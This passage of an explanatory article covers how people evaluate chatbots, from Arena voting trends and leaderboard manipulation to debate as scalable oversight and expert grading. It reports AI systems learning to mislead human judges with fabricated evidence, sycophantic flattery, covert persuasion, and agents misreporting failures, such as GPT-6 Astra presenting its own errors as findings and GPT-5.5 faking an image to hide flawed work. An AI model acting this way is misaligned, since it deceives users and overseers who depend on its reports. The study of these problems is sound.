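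| The same voter judging the same pair | 2.30 |
| Newcomers' first votes, by month of arrival | 1.25 |

The rise within individual voters is the best evidence that a change in who was voting doesn't explain the trend. This evidence is imperfect because the researchers identified voters by network address, which an office or a family may share. Newcomers' first votes also became harsher. They had presumably already used better chatbots elsewhere.

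The most serious remaining alternative explanation for the rise is that prompts became harder. The published log contains no prompts, only labels such as "complexity" and "creativity" that a language model assigned to them. These labels and the other recorded features explained only about 2% of the variation in votes. Chen and colleagues calculate that unrecorded features could account for the whole rise only if prompts explained about 23% of the variation, assuming those features were as closely tied to time as the recorded ones. That is much more than 2% but not absurd, since whether both answers fail surely depends a great deal on the question. The rise also appears on easy prompts, so harder questions probably don't explain all of it, though they may explain part.

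The difference between the two verdicts makes sense if a voter compares each answer with a standard in her head. Suppose one answer deserves 6 out of 10 and the other 4. A voter who accepts anything from 5 upwards chooses the first. If a year later she accepts nothing below 7, she rejects both, although the first is still better by the same amount. Her standard doesn't affect her choice when she only has to say which answer is better.

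A rising standard can still change the ranking indirectly, because votes that become "both are bad" no longer count as decisive. If those votes would have favoured one model unusually strongly, losing them helps the other. The flat trend in 2024 suggests that this did not happen on average.

Chen and colleagues explain the changing standard with adaptation-level theory, a 1960s account in which people judge things against a blend of their past experiences. The blend apparently changes slowly, since voters were no harsher immediately after the website had shown them a strong model than after a weak one. The data can't show whether voters demanded better answers or became better at noticing flaws, and the study didn't record which other AI systems they had used.

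Raters' standards can fall as well as rise. On Arena they rose, so a vote of "good enough" came to require a better response. On one online market for freelance work, average ratings rose sharply over the years without a matching rise in quality, so a score of 4.8 there now indicates lower quality than it used to.

A person who judged AI progress by satisfaction alone would have missed nearly all of it between May 2023 and August 2024. Chen and colleagues estimate that a typical Arena model from the end of that period would have scored 78% against a typical one from the start. Yet "both are bad" made up 19.4% of all votes at the start and 20.6% at the end. A user may therefore be right that chatbots still let her down about as often as they did last year, even if the chatbots have improved enormously.

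The same drift can make a fixed product seem to decline. Users often say that a chatbot has "got dumber", and sometimes it has changed. Another team, led by Lingjiao Chen, found that the model behind ChatGPT behaved differently in June 2023 than it had in March. But 17 of 18 unchanged models with enough votes also seemed to get significantly worse when judged only by how often voters rejected both answers. Subtracting the rise seen in votes on all the other models reduced the average trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. An individual could make a similar correction by saving old answers and reading them next to new ones.

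### Karpathy's poll

The release of GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025 led to a public argument about whether ordinary voters can recognise a better model. Andrej Karpathy posted five prompts on X with two answers to each, one from GPT-4.5. Kowatek's *Industry observers say GPT-4.5 is an “odd” model, question its price* quotes him as saying that people could vote for the better answer and that he would reveal after eight hours which model had written which. Investing.com's *GPT-4.5* (2025) gives the results.

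| Prompt | Votes for GPT-4.5 |
|---|---|
| A comic exchange of insults between the two models | 56% |
| A stand-up routine about OpenAI | 43% |
| A new literary genre that mixes cyberpunk, magic and ancient myth | 35% |
| A retired search engine's nostalgic poem | 35% |
| A to-do list for a black hole with impostor syndrome | 36% |

GPT-4.5 lost to an older model on four of the five prompts. Investing.com identifies the older model as GPT-4, but Willison's *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5* identifies it as GPT-4o. GPT-4o is later and more polished than GPT-4, so a loss to it would be a little less surprising.

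Karpathy had preferred GPT-4.5's answer every time. According to TBPN Digest's *GPT-4.5 reviewed* (2025), he suggested he had "high taste" and could appreciate things casual readers missed, such as a sharper insult or a cleverer rhyme scheme. Others agreed. The forecaster Peter Wildeford wrote that ranking models by their prose requires people to recognise good writing, and that many can't. The writer Nabeel Qureshi found the difference between the two poems "stark and obvious".

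This explanation could be true. Socrates would have expected it, and a reader who knows little poetry may well prefer an obvious rhyme to a subtle one. But Karpathy knew which model had written each answer, so his own preference was not blind. The argument is also circular if the only evidence that a voter has good taste is that she chose GPT-4.5. Nguyen suggested that art appreciation may be a cognitive island, a field where people can't use outside results to identify the experts. A fairer test would hide the models' names from people with a record of good judgment, such as experienced poetry editors, and check whether these judges agree with one another.

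Some readers replied that the pairs differed too little for taste to matter. One argued that anyone who saw them without context would mainly notice how alike they were, with the same unfunny jokes and clumsy verse on both sides. By contrast, when GPT-3 and GPT-4 appeared, people had quickly found questions that the new model answered and the old one failed.

In *On GPT-4.5*, Zvi Mowshowitz sided with the voters on four of the five prompts. He often thought both answers were bad and chose the one that was "modestly less awful". He also asked Claude which answers were GPT-4.5's, which ones the public had preferred and which were better, and its guesses looked random. This supports the view that the differences were slight, but that can't explain all the results. If voters had seen no difference, each poll should have been near 50%, and a share of 35% would be hard to attribute to chance even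 with only about 90 votes.

The small number of prompts matters more than the number of voters. If most people would prefer GPT-4.5's answer on 57% of all creative prompts, it would still lose at least four of five randomly chosen prompts about 11% of the time, even if a million people voted on each. Karpathy's poll is therefore weak evidence about which model is the better writer, though it is good evidence about the ten pieces of writing it compared.

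People preferred GPT-4.5 in larger comparisons. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) reports that its testers chose the model over GPT-4o in 56.8%, 63.2% and 57.0% of queries in three comparisons. OpenAI selected the testers and had a product to sell, but Arena voters, whom it did not select, also liked the model. Analytics Vidhya (2025) reports that GPT-4.5 reached first place on Arena in March, with an average win rate of 56% against all other models. Even a top-ranked model loses often, so a few defeats are not very surprising.

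GPT-4.5 has a clearer advantage over GPT-4o in OpenAI's benchmark results. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, GPT-4.5 got 62.5% right and GPT-4o got 38.2%. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, they scored 71.4% and 53.6%. Karpathy's five prompts asked for jokes, verse and invented genres, so even a voter who judged the answers fairly could have learnt almost nothing about this difference in knowledge.

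### What the ranking measures

The Arena ranking measures what its visitors prefer on the prompts they bring, which is related to capability but not the same. The link is clear over long periods. Between May 2023 and August 2024, as models became clearly more capable, the average rating of the models in use rose by 245 points. By the end, 80% of the models voters saw ranked above every model from the first month.

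The link is weaker among models of the same generation. When voters put GPT-4.5 first, OpenAI already had a smaller reasoning model, o3-mini, that easily beat it on several benchmarks at its high effort setting. o3-mini scored 87.3% to GPT-4.5's 36.7% on a mathematics competition, and 61.0% to 38.0% on a programming test. But it answered only 15% of SimpleQA questions correctly. Visitors had good reason to prefer GPT-4.5 for questions about obscure facts but should have chosen o3-mini for hard equations, and a single ranking can't reflect that difference.

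Voters also respond to how an answer looks. Steyvers and colleagues' participants trusted longer explanations more, although the extra words did not help them spot mistakes. A model that writes long, neatly formatted answers may win votes for the same reason. Statisticians can estimate this effect by adding a term to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(*R*ₐ − *R*ᵦ + *sx*)/400))

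Here *x* is the difference in length between the two answers, and *s* is the number of rating points each extra unit of length is worth. The computer estimates *s* and the ratings together from all the votes. Suppose A beats B in 64% of decisive votes, a lead of 100 points, but A's answers are always twice as long, and doubling the length is worth 40 points. The corrected lead is 60 points, so A should win about 59% of the time when the answers are equally long.

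Chatbot Arena introduced a correction of this kind in 2024, covering length and formatting such as headings, lists and bold type, and later made it the default. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival ranking that also corrects for how long each answer takes to load. These corrections work only for features a computer can count. A warm or confident tone may also win votes, and its effect would still count toward a model's measured strength.

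A correction can also remove too much. Some answers are longer because they cover something the shorter ones left out, and a numbered list makes instructions for assembling a wardrobe easier to follow. If stronger models tend to write longer answers because they have more to say, part of their strength will be counted in *s*. The corrected ranking is better for finding out which model has more to offer beyond its presentation, while the uncorrected one is better for predicting which answer visitors will like.

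Developers can also distort the ranking. In 2025, Shivalika Singh and colleagues reported that a few companies had been able to privately test many unreleased versions on the Arena and publish only the results they liked. Meta had tested 27 before it released Llama 4. If all 27 had been equally good and chance typically moved each rating by 10 points, the highest rating would be about 20 points too high on average, enough to overtake a slightly better model from a company that had tested only one. If the versions differed in quality, part of the winner's lead would be real. The error would shrink once the chosen version collected new votes.

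Singh and colleagues also found that the Arena showed closed commercial models to voters more often than other models. This gave the developers of those models more data on what voters like and made the models' ratings more precise. As Chen and colleagues note, Singh's team also argued that old votes stop being a fair guide when prompts change and models retire. The "pickier" study partly eases this worry, since it found no drift in who won during 2024, but it did not compare votes on identical prompts.

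The platform replied to the complaint about private testing that any developer could submit models, and that it was not unfair to the others if one chose to submit more. That answers the charge of favouritism, at least if every developer knew about the option. It does not answer the statistical objection that the best score from 27 submissions is too high, partly through luck, even if competitors could have submitted as many.

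The platform was more willing to admit a problem with one Llama 4 entry, a version that Meta had customised to win votes and that differed from the model Meta released. In a statement that Willison reproduced in April 2025, the platform said that Meta should have made this clearer and that it was updating its own policies to keep evaluations fair and reproducible. The platform began as a student project and has since become a company, and developers still quote its rankings when they launch a model.

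Even without manipulation, a ranking can depend on very few votes. Chen and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Jenny Huang and colleagues, which found that removing a handful of preferences can change which model comes first. This is less alarming than it sounds, because the researchers look for the votes that matter most rather than removing votes at random. Suppose A beats B by 20,005 votes to 19,995. Deleting 11 of A's votes would put B in front, but chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 200 votes between two equal models, so A's lead of 10 was not evidence that A is better.

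The result is more troubling for leads that pass the usual statistical test. With 40,000 votes, a lead of about 390 would be significant at the 5% level, but deleting 390 well-chosen votes, 1% of the total, would erase it. With a million votes, deleting 0.2% would be enough to erase a lead that was just significant. Random error would almost never remove votes so selectively, but dishonest voters could have the same effect by adding votes for their favourite, and so could a small change in who visits the site. A subscriber who sees two models a few points apart at the top of the table would therefore do better to treat them as tied and choose by price or by how they handle her own requests.

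## What happens when models are trained to please their judges?

Developers use people's judgments to train models as well as to rank them, and this can weaken the link between a good impression and real capability. A convincing answer is evidence that a model is right only if right answers convince people more often than wrong ones do. Training on approval makes a model more capable if the easiest way to win approval is to be right more often, but it improves only the impression the model gives if making wrong answers look better is easier.

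Suppose a model answers 60% of a judge's questions correctly, and she finds 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones convincing. Then 75% of the answers that convince her are right. After further training, 90% of the right answers and 70% of the wrong ones convince her, but the model still gets only 60% right. She now approves of 82% of its answers instead of 64%, so the model seems much better to her. Yet only 66% of the answers that convince her are now right. If wrong answers convinced her as often as right ones, her approval would not help separate the two, just as Anna's 80% for every answer does not.

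### Three minutes to read, ten minutes to test

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for this effect in two models of about seven billion parameters, which was small even at the time. One model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The other wrote programs to solve difficult coding problems. People judged the models' answers from before and after RLHF without knowing which were which.

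The 35 judges for the reading task were native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students. They could consult the passage, but it averaged about 5,000 tokens and they had three minutes. Most people could read perhaps a fifth of it in that time. Ten engineering and computer science students judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each one and could run it on their own test cases. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

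The researchers trained the reading model in two ways, once using a reward model based on people's ratings of similar arguments and once using one based on Chatbot Arena votes. They had too few human ratings of programs to build a reward model for programming. In a pilot, students had mostly relied on two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark.

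| Task and training signal | Rise in approval, in points | Judges' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of arguments | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely improved. In the first row, the judges were wrong more than half the time after training. They had not put in less effort. The students spent slightly longer on the programs written after training (558 seconds, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them.

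Before training, the reading model's arguments often had obvious flaws, such as starting to defend one answer and finishing with the other. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its fallacies subtler. Both versions invented evidence, but the trained one did so more convincingly. On a question about open-access journals, it supported the wrong answer with made-up quotations full of statistics, and a judge accepted the answer because of them.

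The programs became harder to read, with more tangled logic and fewer separate functions, so the students had to depend on their tests. Each student wrote three to five tests, and wrong programs could now pass all of them. In one example, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests, while the untrained model's program passed 58.3%. The error in the untrained model's program was easier to find because of how the program was structured.

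### Whether the models could have learnt to be right

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll set out to build on this experiment, but concluded from its code that the reading model had little chance to learn anything except persuasion. The training software cut off each passage after a few hundred tokens, they explain in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts). According to GPT-4o, which they used to check, 86% to 88% of the shortened passages did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model was given no passage at all, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check whether it was right.

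The critics repeated the training that used Arena votes, this time with full passages, a newer model (Llama 3.1) and an instruction to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it stayed at about 50%. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages short again, it did little better than guessing. They did not rerun the other two kinds of training or repeat the part with human judges. They also found a milder version of the flaw in the programming task, where about a third of the problem descriptions were cut short.

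Wen's team replied in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?* that training software often shortens texts, and that companies with less computing power than the leading laboratories may still have to accept this. The team had deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long document.

The critics are right that the experiment is poor evidence about how often normal training produces misleading models, but its results about the judges are harder to dismiss. Whatever caused the reading model to argue well without having the right answer, people with the passage in front of them accepted about two thirds of its wrong answers. The disagreement also points to what training on approval probably depends on: whether the source of the approval has access to what makes an answer right. Training rewarded correct answers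 when the full passage was available. Someone who clicks thumbs-up on a chatbot's tax advice without having read the tax code is more like the reward model that had no access to the passage.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025), a later experiment with different tasks, also found that approval can rise while candour falls. It compared a model before and after RLHF. Afterwards, more than 80% of the model's responses received the top rating for satisfaction, an increase of 48%. But on the Marketplace benchmark, the model also produced more of all four kinds of misleading language the researchers measured: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading people with literally true statements.

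### The Llama 4 that voters liked

People can rate two versions of one model very differently. In April 2025, Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) announced a model called Maverick and reported that an "experimental chat version" had scored 1417 on Chatbot Arena, near the top of the ranking. The version that people could download was different. It ranked 32nd when the platform tested it a few days later, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

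Meta had customised the experimental version to win votes. The platform published more than 2,000 contests involving it, and The Decoder describes its answers as long and heavily formatted, with many emoticons. Meta responded that it experiments with many versions, and heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the rules did not specifically forbid customised ones. Meta had also labelled the entry "experimental", but a reader of the announcement could still easily have assumed that the score belonged to the model Meta was offering.

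In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and other members of the platform's team then estimated how much tone had helped, using a language model to label the tone of each answer. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, as often as a model with a 100-point lead beats its rival. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, probably because some visitors had asked the chatbot to insult them. After the team corrected for both style and tone, the experimental Maverick dropped in the ranking and the drier Claude 3.7 rose.

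Length had a far larger estimated effect than tone, and emojis had almost none, so emojis probably didn't win Maverick its votes. The analysis also can't show that a cheerful tone causes people to vote for an answer, because a chatbot may sound more cheerful when it has solved the user's problem than when it has to say it couldn't.

Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* gives the downloadable version a respectable but unremarkable benchmark ranking, 15th of the 101 models the organisation was tracking when it was released. The ranking does not cover the experimental version, which may have been somewhat better or worse at mathematics or programming. But Meta had customised that version for voters' preferences, so manner is more likely than capability to explain most of the gap between the two.

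Developers can also train on what Arena visitors ask and prefer. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from 0% to 70%. Its win rate on ArenaHard, a test made from the same kind of prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. They regard this as overfitting, meaning that the model improved on the test but not in general. Some of the gain may be useful to people who ask similar questions, but it would be a mistake to treat the higher win rate as a general rise in capability.

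### The GPT-4o update

Later that month, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users, and withdrew it within days. This tendency to tell people what they want to hear is known as sycophancy. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company had added a training signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main training signal, which had limited sycophancy.

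Before the release, OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users, and they seemed to like it. Its automated tests looked good too, though none measured sycophancy. OpenAI also asks experienced staff to talk to each new model, which it informally calls "vibe checks". Some of these testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI went with the users' ratings over the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision. It now says it will block a release because of such impressions even when the numbers look good.

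This is the best evidence so far that an informed judge can notice something in conversation that ratings miss. Unlike most judges, the testers had talked to many earlier versions and knew in detail how OpenAI wanted its models to behave. They could compare the update with those versions and with a written standard, while a user clicking a rating button was reacting to one pleasant reply.

Still, none of the testers explicitly reported sycophancy, and some were more worried about tone and style. OpenAI also described their unease after the update had failed, and it has not published how often testers felt that something was off about an update. If they often felt this about good updates too, their unease about this one would mean little. They were also judging the model's manner, which is directly visible in conversation, so their success doesn't show that they would have noticed a drop in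 its ability to do algebra.

OpenAI says in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it focused too much on short-term feedback and did not allow for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The users were not simply wrong, since a person can enjoy a compliment at first and find it irritating a few days later, and an early rating records only the enjoyment. Within two days of the full release, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and feedback that something was wrong.

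Sycophancy especially misleads a judge who tests a chatbot with her own opinions. She states a view, the chatbot agrees and adds a good reason, and she concludes that it is intelligent. Goldman's analysis of agreement applies here, with the judge as the expert and the chatbot as her follower. Suppose the chatbot agrees with 95% of her correct claims and 90% of her mistaken ones. Its agreement then multiplies the odds that she is right by only 1.06, while its disagreement doubles the odds that she is wrong. If ChatGPT would have reassured Allan Brooks whether or not his discovery was real, even fifty reassurances gave him no evidence that it was.

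### Being convinced

Persuasion is a separate skill, and AI systems are now better at it in writing than expert humans. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a person or an AI that argued for it, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell them which they were talking to. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. The table shows how much each kind of persuader moved opinion, compared with an unrelated chat.

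| Persuader | Shift in agreement, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people from Prolific | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI systems | about 13 |

In a separate experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence.

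The AI systems' advantage apparently came from how much information they delivered. They wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to a debater's length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Although these limits removed none of the AI's knowledge, participants' ratings of the strength of the AI's arguments and of how much they had learnt each fell by about 12 points out of 100.

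The total number of claims a persuader made predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims, and participants felt they had learnt as much from false claims as from true ones. Their sense that the persuader had lied or made things up was barely correlated (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate. In the bet described earlier, someone who used that sense to pick the less accurate of two persuaders would be right about 52% of the time.

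These findings resemble those of an earlier experiment, also led by Hackenburg. LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* reports that arguments packed with facts and evidence were the most persuasive, but tended to be less accurate the denser they were. Training models to persuade made them up to 51% more convincing. So a developer can make a model more convincing on purpose, as well as by accident through users' ratings.

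The effects mostly faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The researchers also could not detect any remaining effect on donations after about four and a half months.

Ordinary use of a chatbot seems to persuade people much less than a conversation devoted to one argument. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots for eight weeks. One chatbot covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. It shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. A single openly persuasive conversation, held after eight weeks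 with an unmodified chatbot, shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. The covert chatbot had to wait for the subject to come up, so it may have had fewer chances to argue.

Someone testing how clever a chatbot is may well ask it to defend a position, the kind of conversation that persuaded people most. If it convinces her, she has learnt that it can quickly assemble many relevant points and present them well, which a weak model might not be able to do. But her conviction is poor evidence that the points are true, because people in these conversations were about as easily persuaded by false claims as by true ones.

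Neither experiment shows that persuasive models are less accurate than other sources. The policy questions had no agreed right answer, so a change of mind was neither an error nor a correction. The researchers had also told the AI systems which side to take. Accuracy varied widely in Hackenburg's experiments, where some models made a smaller share of false claims than the human persuaders and others a far larger share.

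## How can a judge learn more from a conversation?

A persuasive chatbot is less likely to mislead a judge if a second speaker is trying to expose its mistakes. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two equally capable systems defend opposite answers to a question, and a less informed judge decides between them. Irving and colleagues assumed that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

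A judge who reads a debate is still relying on conversation alone if she uses only what the speakers tell her and what she already knew. In some of the most successful experiments, judges had extra help, so the results are harder to apply to an ordinary chat.

### Two speakers instead of one

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) asked judges hard questions about science fiction stories they had not read. Two debaters who had read the story defended different answers, one right and one wrong. Most of the debaters came from New York University's debating team. They could quote short passages, and the website highlighted genuine quotations so the judge could trust them. For comparison, other judges questioned a single adviser, who argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise.

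In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used the same kind of story, with language models as the debaters. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and the researchers kept the one that a model rated most persuasive. The 21 judges again saw which quotations were genuine.

People often have opinions about the things they ask a chatbot, whereas nobody has firm opinions about a story they have never read. Two later experiments took this into account. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used claims about COVID-19. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as supersonic airliners. About half of the participants started with a false belief,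 for example that supersonic aircraft never existed. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated a more specific claim for three rounds, with at most 100 words a turn.

The table shows how often people chose the right answer. In the last two rows, the "neither" column gives two starting accuracies, the first for people who then heard a single adviser and the second for people who then read a debate.

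| Subject and debaters | Neither | Single adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, human debaters (2023) | about 50% | 74% | 84% |
| Stories, GPT-4 (2023) | about 50% | 80% | 78% |
| Stories, GPT-4-Turbo (2024) | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| COVID-19 claims (2025) | 61.4%, 63.2% | 60.0% | 70.1% |
| Little-known technologies, Claude Opus 4.5 (2026) | 51.3%, 41.3% | 48.8% | 57.6% |

A single adviser helped people with the stories but not with subjects they already had beliefs about. In the COVID-19 experiment, the accuracy of people with mainstream views fell from 63.4% to 55.9% after they heard one adviser. The adviser also tended to make people more confident, whether or not they were right.

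Judges' confidence was a better guide to their accuracy after a debate. When Khan and colleagues kept only verdicts held with at least 75% confidence, about two thirds of the questions remained and 94% of the verdicts were right. With the same cut-off, 74% were right in Carro and colleagues' experiment.

The 16-point gain in the last row may be partly luck, because the people in that group started worse than chance. If they had guessed again, they would probably have reached about 50%, and with roughly 90 people in the group, 57.6% is not clearly better than that. But another set of participants read the same kind of debate before discussing it together, and their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0%. Across both sets, 61.3% of people were right after reading a debate, which would be hard to attribute to luck.

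The discussion afterwards added nothing. Carro and colleagues got their highest accuracy when groups voted. Group accuracy rose from 43.1% to 62.5%, or from 45.8% to 65.3% when confident members' votes counted for more. But individual members were already right 61.3% of the time, so most of that gain came from the debate rather than the vote.

An adviser who argues for the wrong answer half the time is also much less reliable than an ordinary chatbot. *Confirmation bias* (2025) cites a critique of using such an adviser as the comparison. Someone who always believed a chatbot that was right 90% of the time would be right 90% of the time, which is slightly more often than the judges who read GPT-4-Turbo's debates. Debate is more useful to someone who doesn't know how reliable the chatbot is, or who wants to know which answers to reject.

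### When debate did not help

The judges who did best had software, separate from the conversation, that identified which quotations were genuine. Khan and colleagues warn that without it, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different version of the story and the judge could not find out. Claude's debates about technology had no such check, and people were right much less often after reading them, though their false beliefs also made the task harder.

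In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues also found that debates of only one or two turns did not help people answer hard reading questions. In the 2023 experiment, judges could decide when to stop, and a third of their mistakes came when they stopped after a single round or immediately after changing their minds. In those cases, neither debater could respond to the judge's final reasoning.

The scoring rule in that experiment shows what stopping early could cost. A judge who ended with probability *p* on the right answer after *t* extra rounds scored

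log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*

If she is calibrated, she can expect a score of about −0.47 when she is 90% sure and −0.29 when she is 95% sure, before the penalty for extra rounds. The gain from moving from 90% to 95% was therefore larger than the penalty for three extra rounds.

In 2023, debate between GPT-4 models helped judges no more than a single GPT-4 adviser did. Michael and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not yet have been good enough at arguing or deceiving. Their human debaters helped judges more than GPT-4 did, but their human advisers also misled judges more. Khan and colleagues found a similar pattern when another AI model was the judge. It became more accurate as debaters grew more persuasive, but less accurate as single advisers did.

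This advantage may shrink as the gap in ability between AI systems and their judges grows. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes how Engels and colleagues compared several ways to supervise a stronger system. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability, but every method worked less well as the supervised system became stronger.

Debates that help human judges may not help a chatbot that judges in the user's place. In Carro and colleagues' tests without planted beliefs, GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after debates, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall could be due to chance.

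Khan and colleagues let some judges question the debaters after each round and gave others a finished transcript. Surprisingly, both groups were equally accurate. An opposing debater who knew the story apparently helped judges more than follow-up questions from a judge who did not. A judge with some knowledge of the subject might ask better questions.

Because debate helps a judge decide whether an answer is right, she can use it to mark a model's answers and estimate how capable the model is. The number of questions she needs depends heavily on her own accuracy. Suppose she wants to distinguish a model that is right 90% of the time from one that is right 70%, with the same statistical standards as in the earlier calculation for Arena votes (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detection). She needs about 60 questions per model if she marks every answer correctly, and about 130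 if she marks 88% correctly. If she marks only 57.6% correctly, she needs about 4,200, because her mistakes shrink the visible difference between the models from 20 percentage points to 3. These figures assume that she is as likely to misjudge a right answer as a wrong one.

### Graders who know the work

People can mark a model's results much more accurately when they test it on their own work. The research organisation Epoch AI has done this with tasks its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models in the November round met the standard for Epoch's employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two models roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

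The index had been a poor guide in October as well. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65% in that round (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*), but GPT-6 Astra ranked higher on the index, where it was then tied for first place with Claude Opus 5.5 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The October round had only 11 tasks, all from one employer. Failing one task completely can lower a model's average by up to nine points, so a single unlucky task can't explain a gap of 17 points, but the gap might be different at another organisation.

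Epoch's graders had several advantages over someone chatting with a model. They marked each piece of work against a list of requirements they would also apply to a human employee. They knew what good work looked like, and could compare a colleague's clean, simple chart with Fable 5.1's cluttered one. They could also see how a model had reached its result. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Someone who read only the summary in a chat window might well have found this interesting and missed the cause of the failures.

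An attractive presentation can also hide poor work. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* describes an architecture project for which GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an appealing picture of the building, while its 3D model was flawed. Someone would have to open the 3D model and inspect its geometry to catch this.

AI grading was not an adequate substitute. On the same set of freelance projects, an AI grader ranked the models correctly but rated GPT-5.5 almost three times too high and Opus 4.8 about two and a half times too high. In Epoch's November round, models preferred their own output to better work by humans. A model's account of its own success is also unreliable. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) found that the best attempts to invent a new training technique achieved 15% of the improvement in a recent human paper, and they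 warn in the subtitle that AI "will claim otherwise".

Experts' expectations about AI may also affect the marks they give. One Useful Thing's *Real AI Agents and Real Work* describes an OpenAI test that reduced this risk. Experts with an average of 14 years' experience designed tasks from their own industries, and other experts graded the results without knowing which came from AI.

Grading finished work in these ways goes well beyond conversation, but people can start on a small scale with their own jobs. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* recommends choosing tasks one does regularly, trying AI on them and repeating the test as models improve.

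### A prepared conversation

Suppose a physiotherapist wants to know whether a chatbot can analyse her clinic's records. She took one statistics course years ago and remembers some of it, including how to test whether an average improvement is larger than chance would produce. The table shows how she could prepare and whether each step is based on experiments or reasoning.

| Step | Known error it addresses | Tested or reasoned? | Still conversation alone? |
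|---|---|---|---|
| Write ten questions near the limit of what she can check | Easy questions hide differences between models | Reasoned, from a formula that researchers fit to benchmark results | Yes |
| Decide in advance what counts as failure | Interviewers found meaning in random answers | Structured interviews tested in hiring; reasoned for chatbots | Yes |
| Ask for intermediate claims | Judges accepted wrong answers whose flaws they could not see | Reasoned | Yes, if she checks them in her head |
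| Repeat questions in fresh sessions | Allan Brooks trusted replies that built on earlier ones | Reasoned | Yes |
| Compare two unnamed models | Descriptions of a model changed people's ratings of it | Tested with crowds of voters; reasoned for one judge | Yes |
| Send two answers to a statistician | People could barely tell right answers from wrong ones | Tested, in that expert graders caught serious errors in real work | No |

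She writes her ten questions before opening the chatbot. She can solve eight of them with some effort, but not the other two, one of which asks how to allow for patients who stopped treatment early. For each of the eight, she writes down her own answer and what would count as a failure: a wrong number, a method that doesn't suit the data, or no mention of a problem she has hidden in the question. If she takes the answers from a textbook instead, she is no longer relying on conversation alone.

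She also decides that the chatbot may fail at most one of the eight. A model that is right 90% of the time on such questions would pass this test 81% of the time, and one that is right 60% of the time would pass 11% of the time. Eight questions can't distinguish between models much more finely than that, since even a model that is right only 69% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting them all right.

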